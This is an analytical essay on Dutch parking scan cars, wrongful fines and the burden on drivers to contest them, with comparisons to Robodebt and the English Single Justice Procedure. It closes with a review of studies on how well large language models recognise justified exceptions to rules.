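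The enforcement team chooses a route, in some places using software that directs cars to streets where few people have paid in the past. An officer drives it, switching the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel so that they don't record oncoming traffic. Software reads each plate and looks it up in the National Parking Register, a database run by the national vehicle authority, RDW. If the register holds a valid parking right, the system deletes the data and photographs at once. Otherwise it sends the plate and pictures of the surroundings to a person for review. About one scan in 75 ends in a fine.

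All nine municipalities have a person check the result before issuing a fine, but they do it in three ways. In four of them the review is entirely remote. Officers in a closed office look at several photographs and the plate number, then press a button to fine the owner or drop the case. They often also see the colour and model registered for that plate and its history of parking or fines. Their employers set no time limit, but the authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that officers review tens of images a minute, which would mean three seconds per image at a rate of 20 a minute.

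Three municipalities use a hybrid arrangement, in which the remote reviewer sends an officer to the car if the pictures leave any doubt. In the remaining two, an officer always goes to the car, so the scan only selects which cars to check. The government's public Algorithm Register describes one such municipality, where parking officers inspect the car in person before anyone decides on a fine. The study's appendix classifies the nine differently, with five fully remote and four that send an officer when a case is unclear, so the counts make the arrangements look more distinct than they are.

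### What the photograph leaves out

Suppose a woman stops in a paid bay to deliver a washing machine to a third-floor flat. Loading and unloading can exempt her from paying. The scan car passes while she is on the stairs and photographs her locked, unattended van. An officer on foot might notice the straps and trolley in the back, wait a minute, and speak to her when she came down. The remote reviewer has only the pictures taken as the car drove past, in which her van looks like any other vehicle whose driver hasn't paid.

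In a hybrid arrangement, a reviewer checks the image and sends an officer if something in it raises doubt, such as an open tailgate or a person holding a box. This may not help a driver whose exception leaves no trace in the image, because the reviewer has no reason to send anyone. Sending an officer to every car avoids this problem, but only if the officer arrives before the vehicle leaves. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recommends more visits, which seems right, but it publishes no error rates for the three arrangements, so nobody can say how many wrongful fines the visits prevent.

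Disabled parking permits are also hard for camera systems to check. The permit is a paper card that belongs to a person, who may travel in several cars, and the register does not link it to a number plate by default. Drivers place the card behind the windscreen, where glare or the camera's angle can hide it. Permit rules vary between municipalities. If a permit expires during the long wait for a medical re-examination, the holder can be fined even when an officer checks the card in person.

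Sometimes the system identifies the wrong car. A dent in a plate can make the software misread the number, and the fine then goes to someone who has never been in that street. Reviewers can catch some of these errors from a desk. One supplier displays the registered make and colour on the screen, so a reviewer who sees a red Volkswagen in the picture and a grey Toyota in the record knows that something has gone wrong. But the authority warns that automation bias may lead officers to miss such clues, or to forget how little the pictures show.

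Seeing the whole scene doesn't settle every case, because someone still has to decide what counts as loading. In 2026 a North Holland court ruled against a driver who had put on his hazard lights while quickly picking something up. An officer at the scene would have known all the facts and might still have fined him. The ruling prompted MP Schilder to ask ministers, in a second set of *Vragen van het lid Schilder* (September 2026), whether such strict enforcement was inhumane.

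### How 0.2% becomes 750,000

The authority works through an example using average figures from the nine municipalities. Out of 1,000 scans, 11 lead to fines. Drivers object to 2 of these, and the municipality upholds 1 of the objections. The authority then assumes that 1 more driver was wrongly fined but did not object, which makes 2 wrongful fines per 1,000 scans.

Nine of the fines were deserved, so the owners of the other 991 of the 1,000 cars should not have been fined. Two of them were fined anyway, a false positive rate of 0.2%. At 370 million scans a year, near the top of the authority's range, even that low rate would mean 740,000 people wrongly fined. The authority gives the figure as 750,000.

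The false discovery rate looks much worse, at 18%, because 2 of the 11 fines were wrong. The study gives 15% and doesn't explain the difference. It most likely also uses the ratio of one fine per 75 scans, which is 13.3 fines per 1,000 scans, and 2 out of 13.3 is 15%. The national totals fit this explanation, since 370 million scans at that ratio produce about 4.9 million fines, and 740,000 wrong fines are 15% of that.

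This discrepancy matters less than the assumption about drivers who don't object. The table uses the study's figures of 11 fines and 1 upheld objection per 1,000 scans, and varies only the number of wrongful fines that drivers don't contest.

| Uncontested wrongful fines per 1,000 scans | Share of fines that are wrong | Wrongful fines at 370 million scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 370,000 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 555,000 |
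| 1 (the study's assumption) | 18% | 740,000 |
| 2 | 27% | 1,110,000 |

Under the study's assumption, one in nine uncontested fines is wrong, compared with one in two contested ones. Some gap is plausible, because people with a good case are more likely to object, but nobody has measured it. The authority suggests that municipalities check a sample of uncontested fines afterwards. About 900 randomly chosen fines would be enough to estimate a rate near 10% to within two percentage points. Finding out what happened in each case would be harder, because somebody would have to ask the drivers, and some wouldn't answer or wouldn't tell the truth.

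An upheld objection also doesn't always mean that the scan car or the reviewer made a mistake. Autovisie's *Scanauto's maken veel fouten* reports that, according to several municipalities, many cancelled fines went to drivers who had mistyped their own plate number when paying. AutoWeek's *Lang niet elke boete die door een scanauto wordt uitgeschreven is terecht* gives the example of a driver who parked illegally because of a medical emergency and could prove it afterwards. The emergency appears in the figures only because the driver objected. A measure of how well the software reads plates should exclude cases like these, but an estimate of how many fines should stand needs to include them.

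The national figures are less precise than they look. The authority took the roughly 1.2 million fines that the surveyed municipalities issued in 2024 and scaled them up by population to the 40 largest municipalities. But the two big cities issued 55 and 80 fines per 100 inhabitants in a year, while five smaller cities issued between 5 and about 40, so a different selection of municipalities could easily have given a different total.

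The data also don't show that scan cars make more mistakes per fine than officers on foot. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges in its second chapter that its data are too incomplete for that comparison, but claims in its concluding chapter that scan cars have sharply increased the *share* of fines that are wrongful. The argument that they have increased the *number* of wrongful fines is much stronger. If officers on foot checked 100,000 cars and wrongly fined 0.2% of them, they would make 200 mistakes. An equally accurate scan car that checked a million cars would make 2,000.

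### Who objects, and who wins

Municipalities uphold most objections. The authority estimates that they receive 500,000 to 750,000 a year nationwide and uphold 300,000 to 450,000, or about 60%. The newspaper De Telegraaf found much the same when it wrote to 27 municipalities and received 18 replies. According to Autovisie, drivers contested nearly a fifth of the fines and won more than half of those cases, so municipalities withdrew about one fine in nine.

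Success rates differ a good deal between cities. Figures that the broadcaster NOS collected, and the magazine LINDA reported, put the share of objections upheld at 75% in Utrecht and Rotterdam, 66% in Amsterdam and 37% in The Hague. Blik op nieuws' *AP*, a report on the authority's press statement, gives a range of 40% to 62%. (DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) misreads this range as the share of motorists who persevere until the fine is annulled.)

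A city can have a low success rate for objections because it issues few wrongful fines, attracts many hopeless objections, or is strict with people who made an honest mistake, so the rates don't show that The Hague's reviewers are twice as careful as Utrecht's. Amsterdam, for example, has a leniency policy for drivers who paid for the wrong plate or for a zone just across the street. Its spokesperson told NOS that staff check every scan without a payment or permit by hand and that an inspector goes to the car when they have doubts. The spokesperson therefore rejected the idea that a lack of human involvement explains the wrongful fines. That may be true when the driver typed the wrong plate, but it is less convincing for loading, where a person did look at the case but had the wrong information.

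Some drivers get help contesting their fines, either from a company called Appjection or from legal advisers they hire. Gemeente.nu's *Bezwaar tegen parkeerboete bewust naar verkeerde gemeente gestuurd* (2026) describes an adviser who contested a Haarlem fine by writing to a different municipality, Almere. The court thought he had probably done this on purpose to make the objection harder to handle, and the driver lost. Municipalities therefore have some reason to complain about tactical objections, but businesses that contest fines can only survive if enough of the challenges succeed.

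The study has no breakdown of who fails to object. The authority worries most about people with limited reading or digital skills, since about 2.5 million people in the Netherlands have difficulty reading and writing. These people may be more likely to enter the wrong plate in a parking app and less likely to manage the objection afterwards. Many others presumably decide that €80 isn't worth the paperwork. If so, the people who don't object will include some with an excellent excuse as well as those who knew they were in the wrong.

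### The burden falls on the driver

The woman with the washing machine receives her letter days later. To object, she has to remember the delivery, find a receipt or a customer who will confirm it, and explain why she was unloading and not parking. By then she may be the only person who can still prove these facts, which an officer at the van could have established in a minute.

The letter is little help to the delivery driver. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked, none of the nine municipalities mentioned in the fine that a scan car had been involved, though one of the big cities planned to start doing so. Only one told recipients that they could see the photographs if they objected. The photographs could settle the case for a driver whose plate the software had misread, since they might show a different car. They would do little for the delivery driver, because they show no sign of her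 unloading.

Six of the nine municipalities outsourced every stage they were asked about, including the handling of objections. Sometimes a single company issues the fine, collects the money and judges the objection. Each decision is still legally the municipality's, and a driver whose objection is rejected can go to court. But a company that reviews its own fines has an incentive to uphold them, so it seems reasonable to expect the municipality to check a sample of its rejections regularly.

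Courts don't necessarily relieve drivers of the burden. Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026) reports on a Zwolle resident who had two cars and one resident's permit. He received fines of €81 on 25 and 26 September 2025 because the permit was not active for the car on the street. The court in Overijssel held that he was responsible for activating the right plate. That is defensible, since the permit covers one car at a time. Still, a human officer who knew the street might have guessed what had happened, and the resident had no realistic chance to correct the mistake before the second fine.

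### Fines that arrive faster than letters

Drivers can receive several fines before they learn of the first, which the authority considers one of the most serious problems. Officers used to leave a ticket under the windscreen wiper, so the driver knew about it the same day. Camera cars now check more often, and notice of a fine takes longer to arrive. In the Zwolle case, a resident had told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality failed to store the change properly. The resident received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp in a short time, and then had to contest them all.

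If the scan car passes such a resident's home once a day and the first letter takes six days to arrive, the resident owes €472.80, at €78.80 per fine, before learning that anything is wrong. All six scans are equally accurate. The fines look independent of one another, but they all result from one faulty database entry.

Some people learn about the fines even later. Residents can choose to receive government post through an online mailbox, MijnOverheid, and some municipalities then send parking fines only there. NOS found in 2025 that people who got their fine only digitally were twice as likely to receive a reminder for non-payment. Blik op nieuws reports that the first reminder goes to the same mailbox, and a paper letter is sent only after that. The National Ombudsman has called for municipalities to always send parking fines by post, which would be an easy improvement.

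Drivers often have to pay a fine while they are contesting it. Payment deadlines in the surveyed municipalities ran from 14 to 30 days, and seven of the nine did not suspend payment when someone objected, although a few changed this during 2025. One of the big cities can clamp a car whose owner has more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay all the fines plus €158 for removing the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. Otherwise, the city tows the car for another €461. Six fines and both charges come to about €1,092, and the authority calculates that a driver could owe around €1,000 within three weeks of the scans.

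The 14-day minimum comes from a 1990 law on tax collection. The original bill proposed ten days, and in 1989 members of parliament objected that this was very short for someone who wanted to dispute an assessment, even though they expected almost all such assessments to concern businesses. The drafters were not thinking of camera cars that would issue millions of assessments to private drivers. An ordinary Dutch traffic fine, which has a different legal basis, allows eight weeks.

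### Circuit breakers, night runs and audits

One remedy is a *circuit breaker*, an automatic limit that stops further fines or refers the case to a person once a vehicle has received a certain number of fines. Five of the nine municipalities had one, three did not, and the ninth relied on an unspecified "human measure". The smallest municipality in the survey replied that people who accumulate fines are responsible for getting in touch.

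The limits on fines vary widely. One big city allows three fines in two weeks and then investigates. Another municipality allows one a day. For the resident whose new plate went missing, the first city's limit would cut the six fines to three, while a limit of one a day would make no difference. The second big city allows one fine per location in 24 hours and five a day in total, and also has a warning system for permit holders. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that a driver outside that system could still receive 15 fines in under three days.

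Unlike the logic programs and lists of exemptions in the previous section, a good circuit breaker doesn't require anyone to foresee a lost permit change, a cloned plate or an owner in hospital. A pile of fines is reason enough for a person to look, whatever the cause. Calling the owner after the third fine, as one municipality's procedure comes close to doing, would resolve many of these cases cheaply. But a circuit breaker only reacts to repetition, so the delivery driver, who was in the wrong sort of bay once, will never trigger one.

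The *night run* is a second check of the parking databases before a fine goes out. These databases need updates and are sometimes offline, so a driver's payment may not be visible at the moment of the scan. The system therefore looks up the plate again overnight, when the records should be complete. This costs the municipality almost nothing and should prevent all wrongful fines caused by such gaps. It can't help a driver who has a paper permit or who stopped to unload a washing machine, because the databases never include that information.

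For disabled permit holders, the more promising fix is to record in the register which cars they use. In 2024 the vehicle authority and a national parking organisation launched Parken Plus, an app that lets holders link their card to up to three number plates and look up local rules. It requires the government's digital identity, DigiD, so it works best for people who are comfortable using one. A holder who gets a lift in a fourth car would also have to change the linked plates first, or rely on the reviewer to notice the card.

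The authority reports that some mistakes happened in the same way for years although citizens kept objecting, which is the study's clearest evidence that appeals don't fix the system. Each successful objection cancelled one fine, but nobody used it to correct the cause. Audits could find these recurring errors, but only one of the nine municipalities reported having had both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars. The authority wants municipalities to make learning from complaints part of the process and to include fairness and reporting requirements in their contracts with parking companies. The reporting requirements it quotes currently cover things like average driving speed and scans per hour.

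Public registration is a weaker check, but it lets outsiders see what the cars are for. By December 2025, more than half of the surveyed municipalities had not entered their scan cars in the Algorithm Register, and the authority announced that it would check every municipality on 1 July 2026. It had found no entry for Breda, but the municipality had one that was last changed on 30 June. The Algorithm Register's *Scanauto* states that Breda's cars also check waste collection. A new task like this brings its own exceptions, so the authority is right to ask for a new risk assessment each time.

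### The minister's answer

Schilder first raised the matter in parliament on 9 April 2026, the day the study made the news. *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (2026) contains thirteen questions, including whether citizens too often have to prove that a fine is wrong when the government made the mistake, and whether wrongly fined people should receive compensation.

Two months later, the interior minister replied in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (Heerma, 2026) that parking enforcement was primarily a matter for local government. He conceded that citizens sometimes have to point out the government's mistakes, but said they can always object, including by post. Asked whether human review should be compulsory, he said that the municipalities in the study already had it and that it evidently did not guarantee correct fines. He declined to call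 municipalities to account because he has no general authority over them. As for compensation, a municipality that annuls a fine refunds whatever the driver has paid.

His point about human review is correct, and it considerably weakens the idea that adding a person solves the problem. The rest of his reply is less satisfying. A refund doesn't cover the time spent on nine objections or the trouble caused by a clamp. When asked whether having to pay a wrongful fine first might harm people financially, he said only that the collection rules take financial consequences into account, although most of the surveyed municipalities had demanded payment during the objection.

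The appeal to local autonomy is also only partly convincing. Municipalities decide whether to buy scan cars and how to review the images, but a national law sets the 14-day minimum, and the parking register is a national database. A ministry note that accompanied the draft reply, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (2026), advised that it was not for the cabinet to judge the use of scan cars. The note mentioned the register but did not consider it further because the questions weren't about it. Parliament could lengthen the deadline, or suspend payment during an objection, without regulating how municipalities use their scan cars.

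### The same burden in other systems

Western Australia's safety cameras photograph passengers as well as drivers, and state law makes the driver responsible for whether passengers wear their seatbelts properly, so drivers have been fined for a passenger's belt. The photo doesn't show whether a child slipped out of the shoulder strap ten seconds earlier while the driver was watching the road. A police officer who stopped the car could ask, and could make sure the child wore the belt properly for the rest of the journey. When the fine comes by post, the child could repeat the mistake on several school runs before the parent hears about the first one.

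Under the Single Justice Procedure in England and Wales, a court can miss a defendant's circumstances just as a remote reviewer can. Since 2015, one magistrate, assisted by a legal adviser, has been able to decide minor cases on paper, including speeding, driving without insurance and not having a television licence. The defendant is notified by letter, has 21 days to respond and may ask for a hearing. Someone who is too ill or confused to open the letter sends no mitigation, so the magistrate sees only the prosecution's side. If a defendant pleads guilty and explains the circumstances, the explanation goes to the court. The prosecutor could still drop the case as not in the public interest, but often never reads the explanation.

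The Magistrates' Association recommended in 2024 that prosecutors should see all pleas and mitigation before a case reaches the magistrate. This is a good idea because prosecutors have the most discretion and can still easily use it at that stage. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on stronger oversight of organisations that bring private prosecutions. The chief magistrate had declared a large group of rail fare convictions void in 2024 because train companies had used the procedure for offences it did not cover. More than 70,000 cases were potentially affected. Magistrates had dealt with each case individually and missed the error tens of thousands of times.

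Australia's Robodebt scheme placed an even heavier burden on the people it accused. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office, and in many cases it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They therefore appeared to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. To disprove the debt, they had to produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier.

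Recipients could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, decided in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those decisions in a higher court, where a ruling would have set a public precedent, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, most of which nobody had successfully appealed.

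## How well can current AI recognise an exceptional case?

A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and often images, can process a driver's explanation in seconds and produce an argument for a decision. The Dutch parking reviewers had little time and no explanation from the driver. Authorities could in principle use an LLM to go through every objection, or even to collect drivers' reasons before sending a fine. How much this would help depends on which parts of the work the model does well.

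To recognise an exceptional case, someone has to notice that it may be exceptional, obtain the facts missing from the file, check whether the driver's claim is true, and weigh the claim against the rule. For the woman driving her passenger to hospital, this means picking her out from thousands of other speeding drivers, learning about the allergic reaction and the ambulance delay, confirming them with the hospital and the emergency service, and deciding whether saving four minutes justified driving at 92 km/h. If any of these tasks fails, she still gets the fine. If a system succeeded at each of the four tasks in 90% of genuine emergencies, and the failures were independent, only about 66% of these drivers would avoid the fine.

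Nearly all experiments so far test only how a model weighs the facts of a case. Researchers write a short scenario containing the relevant facts, present them as true, and ask the model what it would do. A good score is encouraging evidence of the model's judgement, but the model did not have to find the case or question any of the facts.

### Ten rules and a cent too much

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral ran the most direct test in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2026, first appeared in 2025). They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple rule and a reason to break it, and varied the strength of the case for an exception over six levels. In December 2024 they gave the scenarios to 303 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each person answered all ten scenarios at one random level, so about 50 people judged each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google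 and Meta then answered the same questions, between five and 1,000 times per version depending on the model.

In the traffic scenario, a driver is waiting at a red light that may take a few minutes to change. There is no other traffic, and someone on the pavement ahead has fainted. Of the people who saw this version, 83.3% would drive through the light to help. In weaker versions, the person has only stumbled or shivered. In another scenario, a welfare counsellor may give out same-day food stamps only to families with a gross monthly income of $150 or less, and other families can wait up to 45 days. When a family was one dollar over the limit, 79.1% of people would give them the food stamps anyway. When a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10 and the cheapest bag cost $10.01, 92.3% would buy it.

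The models mostly refused to make exceptions. One would not take back a shirt that had arrived torn, because the shop accepted returns only in original condition, whereas 72.7% of people would have accepted it. People also considered the size of the breach: 59.6% approved a pizza delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, and 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models distinguished much less between small and large breaches. People were significantly more lenient than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48.

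The models were most flexible in the traffic and torn shirt scenarios. That is mildly good news for road enforcement, but the traffic question is about whether a driver should run the light, not whether an official should fine a driver who did. Someone might run the light, expect a fine and think it fair, and a police officer who would have waited might still cancel the ticket.

Models can also be right when they disagree with the public. A real counsellor who pays a family above the limit may be breaking the law, in which case the models were right and 79.1% of people were wrong. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness can be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences, and that professionals may follow a policy more closely than laypeople do. Each version had only about 50 people, so a figure such as 83.3% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

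The newest models in the study were also from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, so the exact refusal rates describe the models of 2024 and 2025. Both small, cheap models and some that OpenAI had built for step-by-step reasoning were strict, which is a reason not to assume that strictness disappears as models become more capable. Only a new run of the study could show whether it has.

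In 2022, Jin and colleagues built MoralExceptQA, a test in which models predict whether people would let someone break a rule, such as jumping a queue. According to DiSorbo and colleagues' summary, the models did little better than chance and tended to answer that people would either always allow it or never allow it. Those models were far weaker than any in use now, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

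### What made the models less strict

The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest, which failed, was to tell the model to reason as a consequentialist (judge by outcomes), a deontologist (judge by duties) or a virtue ethicist (judge by character). When the flour cost $10.01, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still refused to buy it. As a consequentialist it refused because its friend might be upset, as a deontologist because it had a duty to follow the instruction, and as a virtue ethicist because keeping to the budget was trustworthy. The consequentialist answer left out the effect on the birthday cake, which a real consequentialist would presumably have considered.

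One possible reason is the way the experiment recorded answers. The researchers took the first word of each reply as the decision, so GPT-4o answered "yes" or "no" before it wrote any explanation, and the explanation could not have changed the decision. An official who reads a fluent justification from a model should remember that the model may have written it after giving its decision.

Making a model reason first helped only slightly. DiSorbo and colleagues calculated the gap between the model's refusal rate and people's for each version, then averaged the gaps. For the $10.01 flour, 7.7% of people refused, so a model that always refused would have a gap of 92.3 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, from 45.3 points to 40.6.

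The third remedy was *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples. Here the examples were the participants' answers, with or without the reasons they gave.

| Training | GPT-4o, average gap in points | Gemini 2.5 Flash, average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

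GPT-4o improved from 42.6 to 15.9 after training on only 50 explained answers per scenario, each about 18 words long. It then nearly always bought the flour and gave reasons such as "It's only a penny more". The paper's abstract calls the explanations critical, but this is true only for GPT-4o. Gemini, which had 303 answers per scenario, did slightly better without them. The two GPT-4o figures are also not fully comparable, because the 42.6 covers all ten scenarios and the 15.9 only five. OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the others. These included the traffic scenario, possibly because its answers dealt with physical danger, so GPT-4o received no training on whether to run a red light for someone who has fainted.

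The last row matters most for enforcement, because no training set will contain every emergency. A model trained on the flour questions also gave answers closer to people's on the other nine scenarios. It could have done this just by refusing less often, so the researchers shuffled the levels of seriousness, comparing, for example, the model's answers about someone who had fainted with people's answers about someone who had shivered. The correct pairing fitted better than the shuffled ones, which means the models had learned something about how serious each case was.

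A model can match people's refusal *rates* without deciding cases well. Suppose 17% of people would stay at the red light. A model that refuses at random 17% of the time would have a gap of zero, yet two drivers with identical stories could get opposite results. When the researchers removed the randomness from the trained models' answers, each model generally refused a given version either every time or never. An enforcement agency would want that consistency, but it would also want to know how often the model's answer matched the one a court would give, which the responses of people on Prolific can't show.

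### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School compare models with real judges. For *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The study varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o ignored sympathy and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment.

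The two researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and directly instructed it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post about the study that the chatbot Claude drafted and the researchers edited. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

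The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on a case about a road accident. Courts in one US state sometimes have to apply another state's law, and states differ in how they choose which law applies. As the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, Wyoming uses a rule, under which courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment varied the court's location, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. Sixty-one federal judges had already decided the same case in a study by law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann.

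GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, and the judges did so in 52% of cases. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50%. The models therefore varied widely in their ability to apply a written legal test, and the newest did best.

GPT-5 showed that it could reach the expected answer to a fairly settled question, which does not establish that it can handle standards as well as rules. To mark the answers, the researchers needed one correct answer for each case, so they followed Klerman and Spamann in assuming that South Dakota's standard points to the state where both parties live. Cases involving the necessity defence often have no settled answer. A commenter on the forum Hacker News also objected that federal judges leave such technical questions to their clerks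 and may not have done the analysis themselves for decades.

### Is perfect rule-following a merit?

Strict rule-following gives drivers who are fined the assurance they want that others in the same circumstances will be fined too. Because sympathy for one defendant can easily be prejudice against another, it also protects people whom a decision-maker dislikes.

Posner and Saran count GPT-4o's strict rule-following as a weakness. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that human judges can set a rule aside when it would lead to a result that is immoral, socially harmful or bad policy. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o judged worse than the professionals because it judged like a student, which Norton and her co-writer found very funny. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, where he asked "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago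 Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

The GPT-5 experiment fits this argument less well. If the judges had departed from the law out of mercy, we would expect them to have done so more often when that helped the sympathetic party. Computertrends reports that they did not favour that party, so it is hard to see a good reason for departing from the law in 48% of cases, which is about the rate that random choice would produce. Posner said in his lecture that some judges had made factual or legal mistakes, though the researchers point out that a standard gives judges some freedom, so a few departures may have been deliberate.

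Sympathy is also a poor substitute for an excuse. Whether a war criminal seems decent has little bearing on whether he committed the crime. The hospital driver doesn't need the court's sympathy, because the law already requires the court to consider the danger her passenger was in. A strict formalist applying the German section on necessity should therefore cancel her fine if the facts meet the conditions.

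Formalism becomes dangerous when the exception isn't written down, for instance when the only relief is an official's discretion to drop the case. DiSorbo and colleagues tested models on scenarios like this. They gave the models a rule with no clause allowing exceptions and, in the case of a late student essay, stated explicitly that there would be none. Much of the models' rigidity might disappear if they were told when to bend the rule. This could be tested cheaply by giving a current model 100 speeding cases twice, once with only the speed limit and once with the text of the necessity defence, and counting how many decisions change.

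### Predicting the reasonable person

The English version of the defence depends on how a sober person of reasonable firmness would have responded, and many other legal tests refer to a reasonable person. An LLM is trained on a huge amount of writing by ordinary people, so it might be good at predicting what they would find reasonable.

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, tested AI models on over 10,000 simulated legal judgements. He ran each question in a fresh session, so that no answer could influence the next, and changed one fact at a time. Some sessions included the information that a safety precaution was common practice, and others that it was rare. When judging negligence, some models gave more weight to what other people normally do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. Human participants did the same, although economics textbooks recommend the opposite.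 The models also reproduced laypeople's formal view of contracts and some odd patterns in what people count as consent.

The models' judgements generally reflected the same factors as people's, but often with different weights. This would be a small flaw for many uses, but it could decide the outcome for the hospital drive, where everyone agrees that the passenger's danger and the car's speed both matter and the dispute is over how much. Arbel regards such predictions as an aid to judges, who could use them to compare their own intuitions with the public's. A more recent study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* by Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel, also had mixed results. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes the chatbots as close to human judgements, with good performance in some areas and worrying trends in others.

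Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), argue that no amount of accuracy would be enough, because judgement can't be reduced to computation when the values behind the law are in dispute. They identify three kinds of case where this happens: the facts are of a type the law never anticipated, the facts are settled but could fall on either side of a legal line, or the judge has to weigh things that have no common measure. The hospital drive is an example of the last two.

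Their argument is a good reason not to expect a model to find the right answer in its training data, since people haven't agreed on one. It is less persuasive as a claim that people must be better at weighing the competing considerations. A magistrate also has no common measure for them and still has to decide quickly. She has the authority to make the choice, but that doesn't make her more skilled at it.

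### When the defendant gets to speak

An enforcement system would have to deal with excuses in the driver's own words. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing this, and uses newer models than the other experiments. Its test set, JuryBench, has 500 invented American criminal cases in which the defendant pleads a justification or asks for a lesser charge. Some defendants claim self-defence or necessity, such as a person who breaks into a shop to escape a pursuer. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants' statements and the profiles of twelve jurors of varying politics, and a practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. Twenty models then played the jurors, both with and without seeing the defendant's statement, and made about 432,000 decisions.

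Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts were equally severe with and without the defendant's statement. When the statement did change the severity, it made the verdict harsher about as often as milder. With Gemini 3 Flash, 15% of verdicts became milder and 5% harsher. With Claude Opus 4.6, 8% became milder and 14% harsher, and with GPT-5.5 the figures were about 9% each. Fifteen of the 20 models were harsher on average after the defendant had spoken, but no model's average changed by more than about 0.6 on a severity scale from 0 to 15.

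Wu compares this with research on human juries, in which an emotional appeal can look like a sign of guilt and most jurors keep their first impression. Another explanation seems at least as likely for some cases. A defendant who says "he came at me and I reacted" offers an excuse but also admits the act, which removes any doubt the juror had about who held the knife. The hospital driver has the same problem, because "I was speeding to save his life" is a confession unless the reader accepts the reason for speeding.

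The experiment can't show whether the models were right to change their minds. Wu wanted controversial cases, and on average the most common verdict received only 64.5% of the decisions, so there is no correct answer to compare them with. The models were also playing characters, such as a liberal law-firm assistant from Chicago, and tended to be more lenient towards defendants from a similar background. An enforcement agency presumably wouldn't assign its software a political leaning, but the results still suggest that a model's response to an excuse can depend on who offers it.

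### The same case, a different answer

A driver's chances in JuryBench would depend on which model the authority had bought, and could also depend on how its instructions were worded. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes experiments on breach of contract in which researchers told models to act as the client's attorney. This made Claude Opus 4.1 favour breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. It had no effect on GPT-5, which was already at its maximum. An instruction such as "act as a fair police adjudicator" might likewise improve one model's decisions and worsen those of its replacement, so an agency would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updated the software.

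A stronger excuse doesn't reliably get a better response from an AI model. In DiSorbo and colleagues' shirt scenario, as the case for accepting the return improved, the Claude models first became more willing to accept it and then less willing. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that a speaker at a Harvard panel concluded LLMs fail as stand-ins for an ordinary reader because of "inherently random and arbitrary choices within their design".

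A model's inconsistency does not by itself justify preferring people, who are inconsistent in their own ways. Wills, who ran a similar test on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, notes that even judges are susceptible to the order in which they hear the evidence. Inconsistency is at least easy to detect in a model. An agency can submit the same case ten times with the facts in a different order and see whether the answer changes, which would be impractical with a magistrate.

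### False excuses

None of these experiments includes a claim known to be false. The person by the red light really has fainted, and in a scenario about university admissions, a doctor's note confirms the applicant's illness. JuryBench's cases are invented and deliberately ambiguous, so there is no correct answer about whether the defendants are telling the truth. A model could score perfectly on all of these experiments and still treat every driver's claim to have a dying passenger as true.

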